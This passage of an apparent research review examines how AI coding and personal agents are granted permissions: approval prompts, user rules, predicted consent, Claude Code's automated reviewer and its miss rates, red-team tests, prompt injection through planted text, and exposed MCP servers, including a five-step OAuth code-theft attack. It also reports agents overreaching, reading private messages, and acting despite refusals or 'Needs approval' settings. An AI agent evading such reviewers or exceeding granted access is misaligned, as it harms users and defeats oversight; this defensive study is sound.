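| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Even with the short description, people approved safe requests much more often than unsafe ones. Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals, and most of that improvement came from supplying the facts. It is uncertain whether the combined statement reduced unsafe approvals more than the log did. The adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt.

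The improvement takes more time per prompt. Anthropic says that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 100 prompts, the median times would add up to roughly 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the combined statement. Few people would spend that long on requests that are nearly all harmless, so detailed prompts make sense only if the agent rarely asks for permission.

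The volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests at worst, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. The studies differed in their tasks, their participants and how often dangerous requests appeared. Hossain and colleagues made half the requests unsafe and gave participants nothing to do except judge them. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw only one dangerous prompt in a session, which is closer to ordinary use. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk when violations are rare, so their 24.2% is probably optimistic for real work.

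Prompts that explain too little also appear in reports of actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was too uninformative to judge. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so even a careful reader would learn almost nothing about what she was approving.

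### What practitioners understand and refuse

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how people think about these decisions, which usage data and experiments don't show. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. They screened out respondents who had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and 107 of the 115 answered the questions about permissions.

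Of the survey respondents, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, and 24.3% claimed partial understanding. The interviewees were less sure, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. They were confident mostly about what they could see, such as changed files and final outputs, and knew less about how the agent decides when to ask permission or what happens to their data. Even among the survey respondents, 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

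Their answers about particular requests were fairly consistent with sensible security advice.

| Response | Request or circumstance | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | A controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Clearly bounded access | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | A request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
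| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Administrator (root) access | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

People who prefer read-only access may still expose sensitive data. Reading can't damage a file, but an agent that can read the payroll folder and reach the internet may disclose the folder's contents. Most respondents would refuse access to sensitive data if they recognised it, but a read-only request for a whole drive may not show that the drive contains payroll records.

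If 82.2% of practitioners are more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment, some of the testers in Anthropic's experiment probably approved the dangerous command because they were in one. This supports the suspicion that the 13.6% figure understates how careful people are with their own systems.

### When they stop checking

Only 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some looked only at one part of a request, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Most said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and with unexpected requests (63.6%).

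A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Deadlines also made people less careful. Still, 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to decide each time.

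Approving requests is only one way to supervise an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents interrupted or redirected agents while they worked, 52.3% checked the finished result, and 50.5% set limits in advance. A developer who approves prompts quickly may therefore be relying on a later check. That is reasonable for code, which she can read and correct before using, but a later check doesn't help with a command that copies a password to another company's server, since the finished code may contain no trace of the command.

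Wu and colleagues found that developers who closely reviewed their agents' code were only slightly more careful about approving actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were less careful than those who hadn't, with 70% often approving some type of action without close review, compared with 43%. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They adjusted for use because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

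### Stated and observed behaviour

Some of what practitioners report agrees with what Anthropic observed. They say their attention fades with repetition, and the testers' performance fell as prompts accumulated. The finding that 22.4% refuse blanket permission is also compatible with the finding that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed checks or told the product to stop asking about Bash.

The survey answers and test results differ most on dangerous requests. Three-quarters of practitioners say they look harder at commands that write, delete or raise privileges, but the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. This doesn't show that the survey respondents were wrong about themselves, because different people took part in the tests, and a person can check deletions more carefully than other requests and still miss most of the bad ones. Salerno and colleagues also recruited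 through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong views on permissions.

Two experiments compared confidence with performance in the same people, though on tasks other than answering permission prompts. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 75.9% of the 303 participants said they often checked an AI's output, but only 8.6% of those who saw just a standard disclaimer noticed anything wrong when an attacker had compromised the agent. Interrupting people with an alert raised this to 25%. The 36 people overseeing agents in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often not the ones that would have exposed the defect. People can therefore work hard at checking and still not reliably know whether they have checked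 enough.

### What an answer covers

Salerno and colleagues warn that products shouldn't treat a user's repeated approvals as a settled preference, since the user may have been tired or in a hurry when giving them.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while using it in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. An agent that looks for another route after a refusal may be doing what the user wants, for example if it finishes the job without reading a sensitive file. But a user who refuses access to one password file may mean to rule out anything that depends on her password, and the refusal alone doesn't show that. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users choose between refusing a single action and refusing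 the whole approach.

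## Do standing rules or automated reviewers do better than prompts?

A product can interrupt its users less often by letting them set standing rules before the agent starts. Each rule allows a kind of action, forbids it, or requires the agent to ask first. The product can also predict a user's answer from her earlier choices, or have an automated reviewer decide for her. All three methods still send some decisions to a person, and the results depend heavily on how that person responds.

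### Rules that people set themselves

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules on people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 US residents supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and tidying up. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

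One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had already examined each action and either allowed it or passed it to the participant. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

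| | Prompts for every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people with prompts (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). On average, a person with rules therefore let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions than someone with prompts, and about one more than someone with automated review. Only the difference from prompts remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant complete most of the required work.

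The rules removed about seven prompts per person but didn't reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, because people set their rules only once.

### Why the rules blocked less

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", so most rules postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions. "Allow" rules let 15 of them run, "never" rules blocked 31, and the other 199 led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

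People with rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for people who saw a prompt for everything. This difference accounts for the whole shortfall. If people with rules had approved prompts at the lower rate, about 80 of the 199 cases they were asked about would have gone ahead. Adding the 15 that went ahead automatically gives 95 of 245, so the rules would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than prompts did.

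Some of the gap in approval rates arises because people who had set "never" for private information weren't asked about it, which left the less cautious people to answer. But the same pattern appears when everyone is counted. The assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with rules (54%) and 12 of the 34 with prompts (35%). Yan's data don't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that setting the rules had already protected them, but nobody has tested this.

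Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. In the case that participants approved most often, 88% of those with prompts let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would probably welcome. But participants also approved some actions they had earlier objected to. Before the task, Yan asked them whether the assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. When people had answered "never" but then set an "ask" rule, they approved 24 of 56 such actions when prompted.

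The categories were also too broad for some decisions. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the unrequested lounge pass. Breadth doesn't explain the choices about private information, where both actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" there, which was reasonable because they couldn't know in advance that both actions would be overreach. Yan suggests that products turn repeated approvals into narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient while continuing to ask about new ones.

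In the group with automated review, the model flagged all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 required ones, and participants decided whether to approve them. They still approved 46% of the overreach. They did no better than people who had to answer all 18 prompts, so removing harmless prompts didn't make people noticeably more careful in this short session. This setup didn't test the model working alone, but blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all seven overreach actions and the three required ones, including the ride to the airport.

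The study used a simulated day, with sessions averaging 11 minutes and nobody's money or messages at risk. The three arrangements differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan also added 19 people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result holds without them. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the rules did slightly worse than in the full sample, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than prompts.

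In real use, rules might also let through more actions they should block than they did in the experiment. Someone has to decide which tools count as "spending" or "deleting", and Yan did this by hand. In a separate test, a model classified the tools from their names and descriptions. Its classifications would have failed to apply a "never" rule to 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Fixed rules on a tool's exact arguments avoid this problem, but they require users to think in terms of file paths and recipients.

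### Predicting the user's answer

A product could instead learn a user's preferences from her past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by choosing whether it could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service. Participants could answer yes or no, either permanently or only for that occasion.

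The researchers then built a system to predict these answers. A language model predicts a person's answer from her earlier decisions, age range, education and stated attitudes to AI and privacy. A second program predicts her answer from those of people who made similar choices. The language model receives the second program's confident predictions as extra examples.

| Predictions | Accuracy | Share of requests covered |
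|---|---|---|
| No earlier decisions from this person | 66.9% | 100% |
| Decisions from 1–4 earlier queries | 77.7% | 100% |
| Full history of 4–16 queries | 85.1% | 100% |
| Full history, confident predictions only | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The 94.4% figure covers about a quarter of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the other three-quarters or accept less reliable predictions. The 66.9% figure is lower than the 69% that a program would have scored by always sharing the data, since 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were to share. That program would have overridden every refusal, whereas the model without any history overrode 31% of them and the full system 15%.

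These figures cover only the answers people were willing to make permanent. On average, participants chose "always share" for 34% of requests and "never share" for 11%. They decided more than half for one occasion only, and Wu and colleagues left those out. Answers to the omitted requests are probably harder to predict, since participants didn't want to commit to one. Yan's participants showed the same reluctance when they chose "ask".

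Past choices are also a poor guide to what an agent needs. Nearly every participant (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once. When participants wrongly believed the task needed something, they shared it about 78% of the time. The system learns to match people's choices, so repeating such a mistake would count as a success. Because it also uses the choices of similar people, it could apply one group's habits to a more careful newcomer. For instance, participants shared the name of a workspace unnecessarily in 89% of cases, probably because it seemed harmless and they weren't sure whether the tool needed it.

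The system is more likely to copy people's over-granting with ordinary data than with sensitive data, which it tended to refuse more often than people did. It wrongly withheld payment details in 87.5% of the cases where the person had agreed to share them. How much over-granting it would copy is uncertain, because Wu and colleagues state that most of their analyses leave out the requests in which they had deliberately included unnecessary data. The accuracy figures may therefore be a poor guide to the requests where people's own judgement was worst.

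Automating these choices could also stop people from adjusting to an assistant's mistakes. Participants became more cautious when they noticed the assistant asking for unnecessary data, and the share who never chose "always share" rose from 17% to 26%. People can't notice such a request if the system has already approved it for them.

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test environment for comparing such designs. They ran six permission assistants, which involved the user to different degrees, in three scenarios with three simulated users. User input significantly strengthened privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the user's mental effort. No assistant did best in every situation. According to Yan, one of the six turned a single decision into a broader rule, and the simulation showed that a rule suited to one case might not fit a later one.

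One of the paper's examples shows why. Somebody emails the user's assistant to ask for details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell. Even if she approves this request, a rule that shares family events with anyone who asks would be far too broad. The simulation is useful for finding such failures with little effort, but its users behave as its developers programmed them to, so it can't show how often real people would approve something they had earlier ruled out, as Yan's participants did.

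### What an automated reviewer sees

Anthropic has published more detail about Claude Code's auto mode than most developers have about their automated reviewers. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings file can't switch the mode on, so a downloaded project can't determine how closely Claude Code checks its commands.

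Many actions never reach the reviewer. As Anthropic described the system in March 2026, the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without review. The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests, the use of outside tools, changes elsewhere on the machine, and any attempt to start a sub-agent.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into approving something. It also removes tool results, because they may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

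Suppose the finance manager asks the assistant to send her report to the auditor and gives the auditor's address. Text planted in a supplier's invoice then leads the assistant to send a copy somewhere else. The reviewer can block the second message without reading the invoice, because the manager didn't ask for that message. But if she only wrote "send it to the auditor", the reviewer can't tell whether the address in the command came from the staff directory or from the invoice. Anthropic accepts this loss of information to keep planted text away from the reviewer.

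The review has two stages. The model first gives a one-word verdict, leaning towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons before it decides. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

Even if the reviewer wrongly blocks only 0.4% of safe actions, most of its blocks could be mistakes when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer would on average block about four of the 999 safe actions and have an 83% chance of blocking the dangerous one. Anthropic limits the disruption from mistaken blocks by giving the agent the reason for each block, so that it can try something safer. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns the decision to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

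By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the reviewer is designed never to approve, including sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, the model passed every uncertain case to a person, who often approved it.

### How much the reviewer misses

The share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses varies widely with the actions in the test.

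| Test | What the reviewer should have stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 overeager actions from employees' real sessions | 17% |
| AmPermBench, April 2026 | Actions beyond the user's authorisation in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real work, but with only 52 actions, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a developer who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each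 change outweighed the benefits.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this weakness with AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts about managing software and servers. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves open what the agent may change, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have stopped, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study. The summary attributes many of these misses to file edits, which the reviewer never saw.

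Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because developers can inspect them afterwards and restore the old version. That works for ordinary source code, but less well for a configuration file, which may change how a server behaves before anyone looks at it. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the project, so the 81.0% isn't an estimate for everyday use. It does show that a company can learn little about how a reviewer handles loosely worded requests from a low miss rate on obvious dangers.

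*Ajar* shows another way that approval can depend on the user's words. It tested auto mode by making the agent propose particular calls and recording the verdicts. Auto mode allowed every call when the instruction for it was in the user's own message. This is consistent with auto mode treating the user's messages as the source of permission. Like Noyan's classifier, it may therefore be vulnerable to planted text that a user pastes into her request.

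### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined flagged sessions to see whether people who use auto mode suffer less damage, which tests with invented commands can't show. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, and came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

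The comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users had to opt in to auto mode at the time, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in how risky their work was. Some developers may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives an agent more chances to do damage, so the comparison could be biased in either direction.

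Counting only flagged sessions could also make auto mode look safer than manual mode even if both led to the same amount of harm. Suppose that 10,000 sessions of each kind contained 63 with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63 in both groups. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked actions attract attention, the rate would be 2.4%. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions in each group or how often its systems flagged them, so outsiders can't rule this out.

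It is also unclear whether the grader treated a click on "approve" as consent to an action the user never asked for, such as a deletion. If the grader counted only the user's original request, the harm recorded in manual sessions includes harm that users approved. That is a fair way to compare the two systems, because prompts are meant to prevent such harm. A randomised trial that assigned developers to one mode or the other and counted harm in all their sessions would give much stronger evidence.

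### The tests Anthropic commissioned

Anthropic also paid two outside organisations to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It gave some of the successful attacks to Anthropic, which used them to improve the reviewer. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is more informative because it suggests that the reviewer improved generally and hadn't just learned particular examples.

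Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could make coding agents take harmful, irreversible actions. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with OpenAI's Auto-review.

This result is weaker evidence for automated review than it appears, because the latest Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks themselves. With permission checks bypassed altogether, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The Codex result is better evidence that a reviewer helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access, and Auto-review prevented roughly two-thirds of those successes. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test, so the present rate may differ.

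### The dispute over opaque review

Michael and Roesner object to automated review for reasons that better results wouldn't fully address. They found that commercial agents tended to offer either constant prompts or a reviewer that users can barely see into or control. They argue that products must be open about when and how a model decides on permissions. They also prefer enforcement that gives the same answer every time, which a language model can't guarantee.

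Their strongest example was the Claude chatbot, which created a draft without asking even though the user had selected "Needs approval". Claude Code's auto mode is easier to defend on this point, and Michael and Roesner note that users can turn it on and off freely. Anthropic has described what the reviewer reads, and users can print its default rules, add their own and tell it which services to trust. They still can't predict how it will interpret an ambiguous request. Outsiders also struggle to check it. *Ajar* had to measure auto mode from inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released the source. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares several automated approvers, ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its results don't measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

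The developers base their case on outcomes. Cat Wu of Anthropic argued, in remarks quoted by Willison, that for prompt injection and data leaks the risks are "far lower than the average human reviewer". The experiment with 1,053 testers supports her, since auto mode caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Even a transparent prompt doesn't protect people if they approve it without reading. Yan's participants reported high control under all three arrangements, including the one that blocked the least, which suggests that feeling in control doesn't show that people are protected.

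The average reviewer is a low standard, though, and a company can set a higher one for important decisions. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Measured outcomes are also less useful when the right answer depends on the user. An automated reviewer can learn that deleting a live database is dangerous, but only the user can decide whether an assistant may read their private messages to fill in a form.

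In such cases, a user's own rules can take priority over the reviewer because Claude Code checks them first. A narrow rule against opening one folder is visible, works the same way every time and doesn't depend on the user's attention when the request arrives. But few of Yan's participants chose to forbid anything in advance, so in a workplace the employer will probably have to set such rules.

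## Do organisations keep agents' access under control?

Before an organisation can set rules for its agents, it has to know which agents it runs, what each one can access and who is responsible for it. There is plenty of advice on how to do this, but much less evidence on whether organisations follow it. Most of that evidence comes from outside the organisations. Researchers can scan the internet for tool servers that anyone can access, but they can't see how a company manages the access it has granted.

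### Advice to organisations

In July 2026, Microsoft advised companies to give every agent its own identity, a written purpose and a named owner. Each role should cover one small task, such as creating a draft ticket, and the agent should be able to use only approved tools. If a job needs more access, the extra permission should expire when the job ends. Companies should review access regularly, remove stale permissions, reapprove an agent when its work changes substantially, and practise shutting it off. Microsoft suggested that companies list their agents and remove broad roles within 30 to 90 days, before they deploy more.

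Microsoft's guidance also describes how access grows when nobody does this. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so they add more write access than the job needs, and nobody reviews the role again. The account is plausible, since excess access is easy to overlook, but Microsoft doesn't say how often this happens. It also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for managing identities.

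Governments give similar advice, though it is not enforceable. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises developers to limit the tools available to each agent, and China's industry ministry has recommended that agents never run with administrator privileges.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing more detailed guidance. It began in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), NIST proposed to test this in its laboratories with commercial products and publish a practical guide.

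The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). NIST used them to write ten design principles, published on 27 October. Under these principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

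The practical guide is still some way off. As of 17 November 2026, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments, and there was no draft project description. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) Companies needn't wait for the guide, though. NIST's August post *Back to the Future* argues that most of the problems with agents' access are decades old, and that existing standards let a company issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions for a single service.

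### Servers that anyone can call

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, counted the MCP servers they could find on the open internet. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for text typical of MCP and found 28,715 addresses. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP session, and 7,973 replied as a live server would. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

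| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who finds a server in the first row can list its tools and call them. How much harm this could do depends on what the tools can access. A server that searches public documentation, for example, may not need a login. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was connected to a company's customer records and meant for internal use, but anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The paper doesn't report how many open servers the researchers examined, so this case can't be used to estimate how many others expose real data.

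The figures also don't show how many organisations have a problem. The researchers counted each combination of internet address and port as a server, so one organisation could appear many times. When they later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, 387 were redundant, for example because several addresses led to the same deployment. If the open servers include a similar share of duplicates, they belong to far fewer than 3,233 owners.

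### Flaws in 119 OAuth servers

A server that uses OAuth can still give access to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues tested for this only on servers with dynamic client registration, which lets a new application register itself, because registering by hand with each server would have taken too long. They did not test most of the OAuth servers.

| Step | Servers left |
|---|---|
| All servers using OAuth | 2,428 |
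| Advertised automatic registration | 1,118 |
| After removing 387 redundant servers | 731 |
| After removing 32 that needed no authentication | 699 |
| After removing 573 that the researchers couldn't test | 126 |
| After removing 7 that skipped the user's part in the process | 119 |

Each of the remaining 119 servers had at least one flaw, and together they had 325. The most common flaw, present in 114 servers, let anyone anonymously register an application with any return address. The server sends the authorisation code to that address after the user approves. If the finance manager's cloud drive had an MCP server with this flaw, an attack could go as follows.

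1. The attacker registers an application and gives his own website as the return address.
2. He sends the manager a link that starts an authorisation request for this application.
3. She follows the link, logs in to the real service and approves the request.
4. The server sends the authorisation code to the attacker's website.
5. He exchanges the code for an access token and can use the server's tools as her.

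The attack fails if she ignores the link or refuses the request. But on 72 of the servers, the consent page didn't show the return address, which would have been her best clue. Another common flaw, on 81 servers, weakened PKCE. This safeguard ties an authorisation code to the application that requested it, so that a thief can't use a stolen code. The researchers confirmed every flaw by hand but did not take over any real accounts. Their reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

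All 119 servers tested had a flaw, but flaws may be less common among the other OAuth servers. The 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers found, and the researchers chose them for a feature that the most common flaw depends on. Servers that register applications by hand can't have that flaw. The researchers couldn't test 316 servers with strict enterprise access controls, which were probably among the better protected. Selection doesn't fully explain the result, however, since 102 of the 119 had weak PKCE, an incomplete consent page or both.

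Ordinary websites do badly on such tests too. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attempts to weaken PKCE succeeded against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the servers in the MCP test. Agents' servers may therefore be somewhat more vulnerable to this attack than ordinary OAuth providers, although those providers usually have at least one flaw as well.

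The researchers attribute part of the problem to how quickly MCP changed. Its first version, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers, and three revisions over the following year added most of the current OAuth rules. Many developers seem to have built just enough for clients to connect and left out the security checks.

### The August measurement

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, tested what MCP servers' tools would do. Padilla ran four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026, using eleven sources that included directories of MCP servers, code-hosting sites and records of security certificates. The scans confirmed 640 different servers, and Padilla actively tested 414 of them. Of these, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth.

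Some of the 380 required a fixed token or an API key instead, so not all of them were open to strangers. Padilla nevertheless refers at one point to a 91.8% "rate of unauthenticated servers". There is some reason to count servers with fixed tokens as unauthenticated, because the tokens in the vulnerability reports were often predictable or empty and so gave little protection. But Padilla doesn't report how many of the 380 had such tokens.

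The way Padilla's scanner selected servers is a bigger problem for the 91.8% figure. The scanner confirmed a server only if a first request without a token succeeded, and it did not test servers that replied with an authentication error. Most servers that enforced OAuth from the start would therefore not have been tested. The figure describes servers that let anyone open a session without a token, and it would be surprising if many of those used OAuth. Padilla acknowledges that the excluded servers may differ from the tested ones and that the size of the bias is unknown.

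In the more direct count from the 21 July scan, 106 of the 464 servers confirmed that day (22.8%) exposed tools without requiring any credential.

### Why the figures disagree

The headline shares of unprotected servers, 41% in May and 92% in August, measure different things, and the apparent rise disappears when like is compared with like. In the May study, 5,545 of 7,973 servers lacked OAuth, counting both those with no authentication and those with fixed credentials.

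| | May study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Lacked OAuth | 69.5% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| Required no credential to call tools | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464, in one scan |

The August sample has more servers without OAuth but a smaller share that required no authentication. These differences don't establish a trend, because the researchers found their servers in different places, counted duplicates differently and used different exclusion rules. The safest conclusion is that thousands of addresses offered tools to anyone in 2026, and that many other servers relied on fixed credentials.

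Across the 640 servers, Padilla found 687 tools that were described as able to run commands on the host machine and required no authentication. If they worked as described, a stranger could have taken control of those machines. Padilla sent only harmless test commands, so the count relies largely on the tools' names, descriptions and stated inputs. The paper doesn't say how many of the servers offered these tools. The 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla checked by hand and reported to developers are firmer evidence. One was in a document-search server, where a specially worded search made the database return far more than it should have.

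Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 had gone three days later, which suggests that many were experiments or temporary deployments. Only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated critical disappeared. Padilla thinks the critical servers lasted longer because they support real work, but they could equally be servers that somebody set up and forgot. A company that lists its servers once a year would miss many that come and go in between.

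Both studies leave out servers behind company firewalls, where a large organisation would normally keep its internal tools. They also test only whether a server lets unauthorised people in, so they would miss a company that secures its servers but gives its own assistant an administrator's token that nobody reviews.

### What organisations report about themselves

Material Security, which sells software for monitoring OAuth grants, ran the poll of companies that comes closest to covering this question. It published the results in an article that The Hacker News labels a partner contribution. According to the article, 80% of security leaders consider unmanaged OAuth grants a critical or significant risk, and 45% of organisations do nothing to monitor grants at scale. Another 33% rely on manual work, such as keeping spreadsheets, occasionally reviewing permissions, or expecting employees to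 report applications that behave strangely.

The article doesn't give the number of respondents, how Material Security chose them or the wording of the questions, all of which could affect the results. "Unmanaged" already suggests a problem, so it would be odd for a security leader to call such grants harmless. "At scale" could exclude a firm of 50 people that checks every grant by hand, although manual checks may be all it needs. Material Security also has an interest in the result, because the same article advertises its product for finding and revoking risky grants.

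The article presents its figures as a gap between awareness and action, but the 80% who are worried and the 45% who do no monitoring may be partly different people. If both percentages come from the same sample, between 25% (80 + 45 − 100) and 45% of respondents are worried and do no monitoring. The 33% figure for manual tracking is also ambiguous, because the article applies it to "many of the rest". If it is a share of all respondents, 22% of respondents monitor in some other way. If it is a share of the 55% who do some monitoring, about 37% of all respondents do.

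The poll covers OAuth grants to every kind of application, from calendar tools to AI agents. It leaves out agents that use API keys or an employee's logged-in browser, which are harder to monitor because the company may have no grant to look up. The published results also don't show whether a company has a list of its agents, when it last reviewed their access, or how many unused permissions it removed. These are the practices that Microsoft recommends most specifically.

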